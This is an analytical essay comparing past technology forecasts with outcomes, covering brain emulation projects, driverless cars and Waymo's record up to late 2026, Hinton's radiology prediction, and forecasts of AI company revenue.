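Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, directed the Blue Brain Project, which built computer models of parts of the rat brain. In July 2009 he told a conference in Oxford that it was "not impossible to build a human brain" and that "we can do it in 10 years" (Fildes, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*). The project's best-known model, from 2015, has about 31,000 neurons of rat cortex, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

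Markram then founded the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with a promise of €1 billion. Early on, he said it would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the project received €607 million and ended in September 2023 without doing so. It had changed direction several times. In 2014, Markram and two fellow directors cut much of its research on cognition, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The board dissolved the directors' committee the next year. Later work produced 3D maps of about 200 brain regions and a detailed map, with about 5 million neurons, of one part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* (2023) counts more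 than 3,000 publications, but one of the project's members, Yves Frégnac, still saw only "bits of the brain".

Kurzweil, an inventor and author, has given many more dates. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a 1999 review of one of his books, lists the scanning forecast in the table. His date for a complete working model is 2029. In 2010, Gizmodo's *Reverse-engineering of human brain likely by 2020* gave the date as 2020, and the biologist PZ Myers attacked him for it in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. But *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013) quotes Kurzweil as having "consistently said 2029", and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives the same year. The 2020 date was probably a press error rather than a failed forecast.

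Koch, a neuroscientist, made his forecast as a bet with the philosopher David Chalmers. Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* describes the stake as a case of wine and the target as a "clear" neural pattern. Snaprud (2018), in *The Consciousness Wager*, describes it as a bet on whether science can explain "the feeling of being". That is a much harder target, because researchers might find a pattern of activity that always accompanies consciousness and still not know why it does. Koch conceded in June 2023. An even bet shows only that he thought success more likely than not, so losing it is weak evidence of bias.

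Dalrymple, then at MIT, chose a much smaller nervous system, that of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. He planned to switch its neurons on and off with light many thousands of times and record what happened. In 2011 he expected to finish in two or three years, and wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* reports that he abandoned the project in 2012 and that the problem was still open in 2025.

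### Growth in brain data

Simulating a brain requires data about a real one and enough computing power to run the model. Explaining how the brain works is a further step, which forecasters have often assumed would quickly follow from having the data and computing power. In *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything*, a Computerwoche interview about his 2005 book, Kurzweil said that the amount of brain data was doubling every year and that researchers could "rather rapidly" turn it into mathematical models.

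The 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University is a more careful starting point. It set out what it would take to copy a brain in software. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) classifies the idea of scanning and simulating a brain as a plan, meaning a claim that a method would work if someone carried it out. Nobody has carried out this plan yet, so the claim remains untested. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the necessary tools have improved since the roadmap.

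| Measure | Earlier figure | Figure in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once, electrodes | A few hundred (2008) | Several thousand |
| Neurons recorded at once, calcium imaging | A few thousand (2008) | About 1 million in a mouse |
| Neurons recorded at once, voltage imaging | Hundreds (2008) | Tens of thousands |
| Cost of mapping one neuron | $16,500 (worm, 1986) | About $100 (young zebrafish) |

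Calcium imaging films neurons that glow when calcium enters them, which happens as they fire. It records the most cells but often takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second, too slow to catch each electrical impulse. Voltage imaging can catch each impulse, but so far only in short recordings. To compare methods, Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons by the number of measurements per second, counting at most 200 measurements per second. On this measure, recording capacity has grown about 100-fold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. Doubling every year, as Kurzweil assumed, would have multiplied it by about 130,000. His rate was for all brain data, including scans, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the recordings that a simulation needs grew far more slowly than he assumed.

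Wiring maps (connectomes) have also improved greatly. In October 2024, scientists from 127 institutions published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in 2025. The largest dense map from a mouse, also from 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals). The largest human sample is about the same size, but is only 0.00007% of a brain. Researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

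Recording is much harder to extend to large brains than mapping is. Researchers can slice a dead brain and photograph it for as long as they like, but light reaches only about 750 micrometres into living tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best recordings covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's nervous system.

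*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost of mapping a brain will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. Costs halved about every five years between 1986 and 2025, and would now have to halve every nine months to reach that. The long-term average may be a poor guide, because AI has recently taken over much of the work of tracing neurons through the images. Even so, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a whole mouse brain of $200 million to $300 million for imaging and a further $7 billion to $21 billion for people to check the tracing. For 70 million neurons, that comes to roughly $100 to $300 each.

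### Computing power and explanation

The computing power needed to simulate brains is further along than the data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a simplified mouse brain in real time takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which one modern graphics processor can supply. It also takes one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. Researchers have used large clusters to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but the neurons were very simple and the connections were not measured in any person.

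A simulation's size is weak evidence that it resembles a brain. In November 2009, the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced that his team had simulated a cat brain, and won a major computing prize for it. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* recounts that Markram challenged the claim in an open letter to IBM, a few months after promising a human brain himself. Forecasts of a simulated human brain might look nearly right if success were measured by the number of simulated neurons.

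Kurzweil put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, the same kind of brain-based estimate that Cotra later used for AI training. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he acknowledged that his forecasts of brain-like software were more disputed than those of hardware. But when a sceptic suggested in 2000 that he was underestimating the brain's complexity, he replied in terms of hardware, saying that if he was wrong by a factor of a thousand, success would come only nine years later. Computing per dollar actually grew by 32% a year between 2006 and 2021, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes about 25 years. More importantly, his reply holds only if the obstacle is a lack of computing power, and faster computers do not measure how strongly two neurons affect each other.

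He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly compact because the genome contains it. He estimated that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain. Myers objected that genes do not contain a plan of the finished brain, which forms as cells and molecules interact over a long period of growth. The worm is a good test of the argument. Its genome is about a thirtieth as long as the human one, and scientists published the sequence in 1998. If a short genome made a brain easy to reconstruct, someone should have reconstructed the worm's, which has only 302 neurons.

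### Why a wiring map isn't a working model

John White and his colleagues published a nearly complete map of the worm's wiring in 1986, which they had assembled from five animals. In a simple model of the kind that researchers build from such maps, each neuron's voltage V changes according to

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − E) + Σ wⱼ × sⱼ(t)

Here C is the charge the cell stores for each volt, g is how quickly charge leaks away, E is the resting voltage, sⱼ(t) is the activity of neuron j, and wⱼ is the strength of the connection from j. Activity in neuron j makes the cell more likely to fire if wⱼ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In many models the cell fires when V passes a threshold.

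The map shows which neurons j belong in the sum, but not C, g, E or the threshold, and the number and size of the synapses are only a rough guide to wⱼ. Electron microscope images often do not even show whether a connection excites or inhibits. Just 20 connections of unknown sign allow over a million combinations of signs, and the worm has thousands of synapses. One much-publicised worm robot of 2014 apparently avoided the problem by setting every strength to +1 or −1, according to *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*.

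For decades, neuroscientists measured the electrical properties of cells by attaching a tiny electrode to each one, which is practical for about three neurons at a time. Modellers who lacked these measurements chose values that made the model behave correctly. A group at Hiroshima University did this in 2004, and its virtual worm responded to a poke on the head much as a real one does. But many different sets of values can produce the same response, and a set that works for pokes may fail when the worm looks for food.

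Recording more neurons does not necessarily show which values are right. Suppose neuron A affects neuron C both directly and through neuron B, and B always fires when A does. Recordings of all three show the total effect of A on C, but not how much of it passes through B. An experimenter can measure that share by silencing B. Dalrymple's plan depended on such experiments, but the tools for doing them on a whole worm were not ready in 2012.

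Measurements of neural activity are now much better, and they have confirmed that the wiring map leaves something out. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton activated worm neurons one at a time and watched the others respond, covering 10,438 pairs. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Synapse strengths and firing thresholds also change as an animal learns, so a model with fixed values cannot behave like a real worm for long.

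A map can still be useful without all these measurements. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from the fruit fly's wiring with very simple neurons. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted activity in neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Other researchers have used the model to predict activity in grooming and movement. Shiu described the model as extremely simplified, and it does not reproduce the behaviour of a whole fly. But it shows that wiring carries much of the information for some short, reflex-like behaviours, so the idea behind the roadmap has not failed completely.

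Scientists also disagree about what would count as success. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes, and note that the field has no standard test for either. The standard in Asterisk's article is a virtual worm that responds like a real one to pokes and light and does not drift away from realistic behaviour over time. Dalrymple's forecast failed by that standard. If a model only has to reproduce some basic behaviour, the Hiroshima group had built one seven years before he made the forecast, and newer models that combine the worm's neurons, body and surroundings do so more convincingly. In April 2026, The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* still urged scientists to begin building a full model, although they now have the worm's wiring and gene-activity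 profiles for all of its cells.

### Armstrong's gradings of Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains enough predictions for specific years to show whether his forecasts were better for computers than for the brain. Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* explains that Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years and told the volunteers not to resolve vague wording in his favour. Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and more volunteers.

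| Predictions for | Graders | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9 volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | A separate online group | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 65% |

Armstrong and colleagues called the 2009 results "surprisingly good" because the predictions were specific and had been made ten years earlier. They were much less impressed with Kurzweil's own grading, which counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct. Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions* graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 7% accurate. The lists differ, but the results still depend heavily on who does the grading.

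Armstrong's published summaries do not give separate scores for hardware and the brain, but the numerical hardware predictions are easy to check, and their record is mixed. According to Rad Geek People's Daily, Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to perform a trillion calculations a second by 2009. A $200 graphics card reached that speed in 2008. He also expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's computing speed by 2009, which they did around 2012. For 2019, he expected a computer costing about $6,000 to match it. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) finds that a desktop computer of that year was about a thousand times too slow. Graphics cards would have narrowed that gap but not closed it.

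The brain predictions for 2019 are too vague to compare with these. They include "significant progress" in reverse-engineering the human brain and algorithms that people were "beginning" to understand. The book also predicted that scientists would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that over 46% of graders could not decide on that prediction, the highest share for any statement, and a commenter pointed out that scientists had long known this. Predictions like these can do well in a grading because little has to happen for them to come true.

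There is therefore no good evidence that Kurzweil's hardware predictions did better than his brain predictions. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil overestimated change in both hardware and biology and did much better on software. Luu blames Kurzweil's errors on his habit of assuming that exponential growth would continue everywhere, without asking what produced it. That habit would lead him to over-forecast any quantity whose growth slowed, whether it concerned chips or brains.

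### Forecasters, funders and critics

The forecasts in the first table come from only four people, who are well known partly because they were bold, so their misses are weak evidence about neuroscientists as a group. No one appears to have run a survey like the XPT to ask a broad panel of neuroscientists when they expected a simulated brain.

Markram also had a strong reason to promise a lot. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not part of the Human Brain Project, doubted that it would have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Markram had sounded more cautious in 2006, when he conceded that an accurate simulation of the human brain was more than a few years away (Fitzgerald, 2006, *Mind over matter*). He may have believed his later dates, but he was also using them to sell the project. Koch and Kurzweil were not asking for money to meet their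 dates, so funding cannot explain every over-forecast.

Other experts expected these projects to fail. Markram recalled in 2006 that researchers and journalists had dismissed his goal as "complete B.S." when he first announced it, and many scientists thought the Human Brain Project's aim far-fetched from the start. In 2011, Jeff Kaufman reviewed work on the worm in *Whole Brain Emulation* and judged that emulating a human brain was "probably hundreds of years" away. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021) found that little had changed since his review. Another reader of Dalrymple's plan gave a 90% probability that no worm would be emulated by 2015, and none was. Kaufman's estimate could still prove a large under-forecast, but for the dates that have passed, the critics' forecasts were much more accurate than those of the people running the projects.

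Newer forecasts come from people with similar incentives. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) concludes that a faithful model of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, is possible "potentially within the decade" for at most a few hundred million dollars. The report also aims to attract new researchers to the field. Its claim is more modest than Markram's, since it concerns a far smaller brain for which a complete wiring map already exists. But researchers have had such a map for the worm *C. elegans* for 40 years and still have no faithful model of its brain.

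## Driverless cars and AI in radiology

When Markram promised to simulate a human brain, nobody had simulated even a worm's. People who promised driverless cars in the 2010s had better grounds for confidence, because prototypes were already driving themselves on public roads. Similarly, AI had recently become very good at classifying images when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Both forecasts still expected machines to replace people far too early.

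### Forecasts of driverless cars

| Forecaster | Made in | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Self-driving cars available to everyone | 2017 | None available |
| Google | 2015 | A finished driverless car | 2020 | A small taxi service near Phoenix |
| Wang Jing, Baidu | 2015 | Driverless cars on sale in China | 2020 | None on sale |
| Business Insider | 2016 | 10 million autonomous vehicles on the road | 2020 | Far fewer without a human driver |
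| Anthony Foxx, US transportation secretary | 2016 | Fully autonomous cars everywhere | 2021 | A few test areas |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Did not happen |
| Ford | 2016 | Fully self-driving vehicles | 2021 | Postponed to 2022, then missed |
| General Motors | 2018 | Mass production of cars without steering wheels | 2019 | Did not happen |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | Up to 1 million robotaxis | 2020 | None |

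The two Google forecasts come from MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*, which adds that Musk made a prediction like Brin's in 2014. Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* and TechYes collect most of the others. Foxx's forecast is in *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021), and Musk's 2019 one is in Zona-M's *This year, let's talk electric, not driverless* (2021).

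Only Google's 2015 forecast came close. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless taxis to the public in some Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. Business Insider's number would be much more accurate if it included cars that steer and brake under a driver's supervision.

Six of the nine forecasts were for exactly five years ahead, although the forecasters made them in different years. "Five years" may mean little more than "fairly soon", as with the laundry-folding dates in Grace's surveys.

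A longer list gives the same result. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reviews 20 forecasts by senior executives from a 2017 chart. None of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true. The chart is older than most of the outcomes, so hindsight can't explain the result, although bold forecasts were probably more likely to be included. The 18 misses also aren't independent, since they all concern one technology.

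### Waymo's service in late 2026

Driverless taxis now operate on a substantial scale. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Its fleet had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), which is 0.4% of the number Musk had forecast for Tesla six years earlier. In July 2026, Tesla's own taxis still had a person on board or in a car following them.

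By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

Waymo made these comparisons itself, and they involve some judgment, but neither of the two issues below comes close to cancelling the difference. People do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so data from older miles may not show how safe the current cars are.

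The human benchmark excludes freeways, however, where Waymo had its most serious trouble in 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on Route 101 south of San Francisco. Another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the permit change to 11 November.

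Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country but continued to operate on ordinary streets. It had already paused freeway rides from May to late July because of similar incidents, and its fixes had not worked. Waymo says no one was hurt and no car crashed in the latest incidents. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that freeway rides were available in only 5 of Waymo's 13 operating areas.

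### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a research group at MIT and founded several robot companies, was a prominent sceptic of the executives' dates. On 1 January 2018, he published his own dated predictions and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a given year.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
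|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed 10 in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | About 15 |
| Taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of one major city | 2032 | A close approximation in San Francisco by the start of 2025 |
| A major city closes an area to human drivers | 2027 | No city close to doing so |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |

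The 10-city prediction looks very good. Waymo operated in five cities at the end of 2025 and 14 by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Brooks had originally meant cars that people could also drive themselves at other times. Waymo's cars don't allow this, so the service arrived in a simpler form than he had described.

Predictions of this form are easy to get right, though. "No earlier than 2027" is wrong only if the event happens before then, and it counts as correct even if the event never happens. Brooks thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall. He also predicted that some city would close an area to human drivers by 2031, and in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* he says that deadline is in "grave danger".

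His prediction for taxis that go anywhere tells us more because it could have failed, and arguably did. In January 2025, he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He does not count it as a miss because people help the cars remotely and the cars sometimes choose a different place to stop. But in July 2026 he agreed to count taxis with remote help when grading the 50-city prediction. If he applied the same rule here, he would have under-forecast driverless taxis by several years.

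How much help the cars need therefore matters. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that he believed people intervened every few miles. According to state regulator data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles from July to September 2026, or about once every 200 miles. This count may leave out brief requests that did not stop the car, but it suggests that the cars drive themselves much more than Brooks believed.

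### Rare events and the miles needed to show safety

Brooks had seen the technology work long before most of the executives made their forecasts. In his essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. In 2012, he rode safely in one of Google's prototypes on Route 101. Waymo did not offer passengers freeway trips in California until November 2025, 13 years after that ride. The state banned those trips a year later.

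A successful ride is weak evidence because the failures that matter are rare. Suppose a car has the same small chance F of failing on every mile, independently of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with confidence C that the failure rate is no higher than F, the car must therefore drive

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

miles without failing. At 95% confidence and a low failure rate, this is about 3/F. A perfect 20-mile demonstration rules out only failure rates above about one every seven miles.

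American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

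Even then, the test would show only that the cars were probably no worse than people. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take 400 years. Google's cars drove 1.3 million miles by themselves between 2009 and 2015, with trained people ready to take over.

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to the minimum in the example RAND calculated ten years earlier. Waymo would need another 66 years to reach 8.8 billion miles at the pace of its California fleet in the third quarter of 2026. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles are enough to compare injury rates, and Waymo's injury figures are better supported than any claim about deaths would be.

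Even with fast progress, reaching a failure rate this low can take years. Suppose a prototype makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its developers halve the rate every year. After eight years, it would make one every 256,000 miles, which is about how often human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash. Someone who rode in the prototype could judge the pace of improvement correctly and still forecast driverless cars several years too early.

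Cruise, the driverless car company owned by General Motors, planned to open a service in San Francisco by the end of 2019. Emerj reports that Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, postponed the launch because the company needed many more miles of testing.

Some rare events also affect a whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm this. That day the cars came to more than 7,000 dark signals, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, a problem that testing one car would not have revealed. Stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service.

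Other drivers and pedestrians cause a different difficulty because they respond to how the cars behave. A computer scientist who had once expected driverless cars to be common by 2020 wrote on the blog Computational Complexity (2021) that if a car always stops when someone runs in front of it, some people will run in front of it. A demonstration on streets where nobody is used to driverless cars cannot show how often people will do this.

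### Maps, permits, liability and fleet cost

A car that drives well in one city needs more work before it can carry passengers in the next. Waymo starts by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, as it planned to do in Germany from the autumn of 2026 (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). Waymo also needs permission. In August 2026, California approved a large expansion covering 18 counties, but less than three months later it removed the freeways from Waymo's permit.

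An operator without human drivers also has nobody to share the blame with when a car causes harm. Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023, one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian along the street after another car had hit them, and Cruise did not fully disclose what had happened. General Motors suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024.

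Adding cars is also expensive because, although copying software is almost free, each new taxi needs sensors, charging, cleaning and a place to park. Waymo had raised $5.6 billion to expand in 2025, when its revenue was running at about $350 million a year. In October 2026, it borrowed another $5 billion, partly to reach 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027.

Removing the driver saves less than it seems to. Waymo still pays for remote staff, and pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. In California, its cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas. A forecast based only on how well the car drives omits these costs.

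### Hinton's forecast for radiologists

Hinton said at a machine-learning conference in Toronto on 24 November 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that he allowed ten years at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that neither of the two leading AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. Gans also separates Hinton's prediction about what AI would be able to do from Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists.

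The prediction was partly right about accuracy. In Sweden's MASAI breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it. Results from 2025 also showed that using AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. But the trial covered only one task and tested AI together with radiologists, so it did not show that AI alone would outperform them on the wide range of scans a hospital produces.

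Developers also turned the research into products. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration's list of medical devices that use AI had more than 1,000 entries, about three quarters of them for radiology. Approval lets a company sell a product for a stated purpose, such as measuring an organ or flagging a possible stroke, but it is not evidence that hospitals use the product or that it can do a radiologist's job.

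At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, an AI tool saves one radiologist 15 to 30 minutes each time she examines a kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). She helped to develop the tool, and few hospitals can build their own, so the Mayo Clinic is probably ahead of most. Even there, the tool speeds up part of her work, and she is still in charge of the diagnosis.

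The number of radiologists has gone up. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic had 400 in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. The American College of Radiology expects the national supply to grow by 26% over the next 30 years. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, which suggests that hospitals still need them.

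In a May 2025 interview for Lohr (2025), *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly in his 2016 forecast and had meant only analyzing images. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to The Decoder, he now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together, with AI making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

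His original words partly support this explanation, because he said that AI would do better than radiologists, not that hospitals would dismiss them. But his advice made sense only if reading images was nearly the whole job or hospitals would quickly hand that part over to AI. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and carry out some procedures.

Radiologists take so long to train that following Hinton's advice would have caused a shortage that couldn't be corrected quickly. A doctor writing in The New Republic in 2024 was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke, and was only in the second year of hospital training eight years later. If colleges had turned such students away in 2016, the shortage would have appeared in the late 2020s. If people use a forecast to decide whom to train, one that predicts the replacement of workers ten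 years too early can therefore do more harm than one that predicts it ten years too late.

### Capability before replacement

In both fields, forecasts of what a machine could do were more accurate than forecasts of how many people it would replace. In 2020, Google's driverless cars worked as taxis in a few suburbs, and AI now helps to find more cancers in some kinds of scan. Human drivers still provide most taxi rides, and hospitals employ more radiologists than before. Researchers can test driving on a chosen route or reading a chosen set of images separately from the rest of the job, but replacing people also depends on the rest of the job, who pays, and who is responsible.

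The pattern weakens if the capability is defined more broadly. Musk predicted in 2019 that a Tesla owner would be able to sleep at the wheel by the end of 2020. Reimer objected at the time, in Business Insider, that a car would first have to cope with conditions such as black ice and dirt roads. As of January 2026, no company claimed to have a car that could drive itself anywhere and in all conditions. Musk's forecast of capability therefore failed, since the technology is still missing as well as the market for it.

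Physical technologies can also spread faster than expected. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later, a growth rate of more than 37% a year that Brooks admits he did not foresee. Waymo planned to add five cities in 2026 and had added nine by September. Software that runs on computers people already own avoids many of the obstacles that slowed driverless cars, so AI revenue and use at work may not follow the same course.

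Many of the boldest forecasts came from people with a commercial interest in them. Lyft was losing money, and the prospect of not paying drivers gave investors a reason to expect profits. The Ringer (2019) describes how such predictions brought headlines and large investments to the industry. Zimmer's forecast of driverless Lyft rides, which Pushing Pixels' *Hindsight 2021* (2021) quotes in full, also promoted a partnership with General Motors. Such bold forecasts are easy to remember and tabulate when they fail.

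A motive to sell cannot explain every error, since Foxx, Hinton and the Computational Complexity author had no driverless cars or radiology software to sell. Some people in the industry were also less optimistic. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said that no company was close to a car that could drive itself in all conditions. Quartz's *The past, present, and future of self-driving cars* quotes him as adding, "We are not even close." Toyota also sold cars, but his forecast was right, so lists of failed predictions leave it out.

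A survey gives a better idea of what experts thought, because the organisers do not choose answers for their boldness. The AI researchers in Grace's 2016 survey gave a median date of 2027 for machines that could drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person. Zimmer expected a much larger change by 2021, with driverless cars providing most of Lyft's rides. The researchers' date may still prove too early, but the typical researcher was far more cautious than the executives whose forecasts people remember.

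## AI revenue, use at work and effects on the economy

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost every forecaster expected. A customer can start paying for a language model within minutes, whereas Waymo needs vehicles, street maps and permits before it can sell a ride in a new city. Forecasts of AI use at work were more accurate, and the many forecasters who expected little change in jobs or economic growth by now have mostly been right.

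| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | About $131 billion by November 2026 |
| LEAP | US work hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| AI Digest survey | Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.625% |

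### Revenue

Annualised revenue, also called a run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company with revenue of $1 billion in December has an annualised revenue of $12 billion, regardless of its revenue in earlier months. Epoch AI points out that the AI Digest respondents probably expected faster AI progress than almost anyone, yet their median revenue forecast was barely half the actual figure.

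Some respondents may have misread the question and forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of annualised revenue in December, which is higher when revenue is growing. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much. The survey gave annualised figures as background, so anyone who multiplied them to make a forecast got an annualised answer. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year. The others were too vague to classify.

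The background figures were also out of date. The survey gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

The effect of the outdated starting figure depends on how respondents used it. The median forecast was 3.4 times that figure. If respondents applied this multiple without noticing the date, they would have forecast about $22 billion from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, so the outdated figure would explain almost half of the error on a logarithmic scale. If they noticed the date, they would have allowed for 16 months of growth. Growing 3.4-fold in 16 months equals growing 2.5-fold a year, which would take $6.4 billion to the median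 forecast of $16 billion, so the correct figure would not have changed the forecast. In both cases, respondents expected too little growth, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025.

The superforecasters' prediction of $90 billion for the end of 2026 was too low for the same reason. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of the year, so the superforecasters were predicting that it would triple. According to Todd, revenue had reached $100 billion by July.

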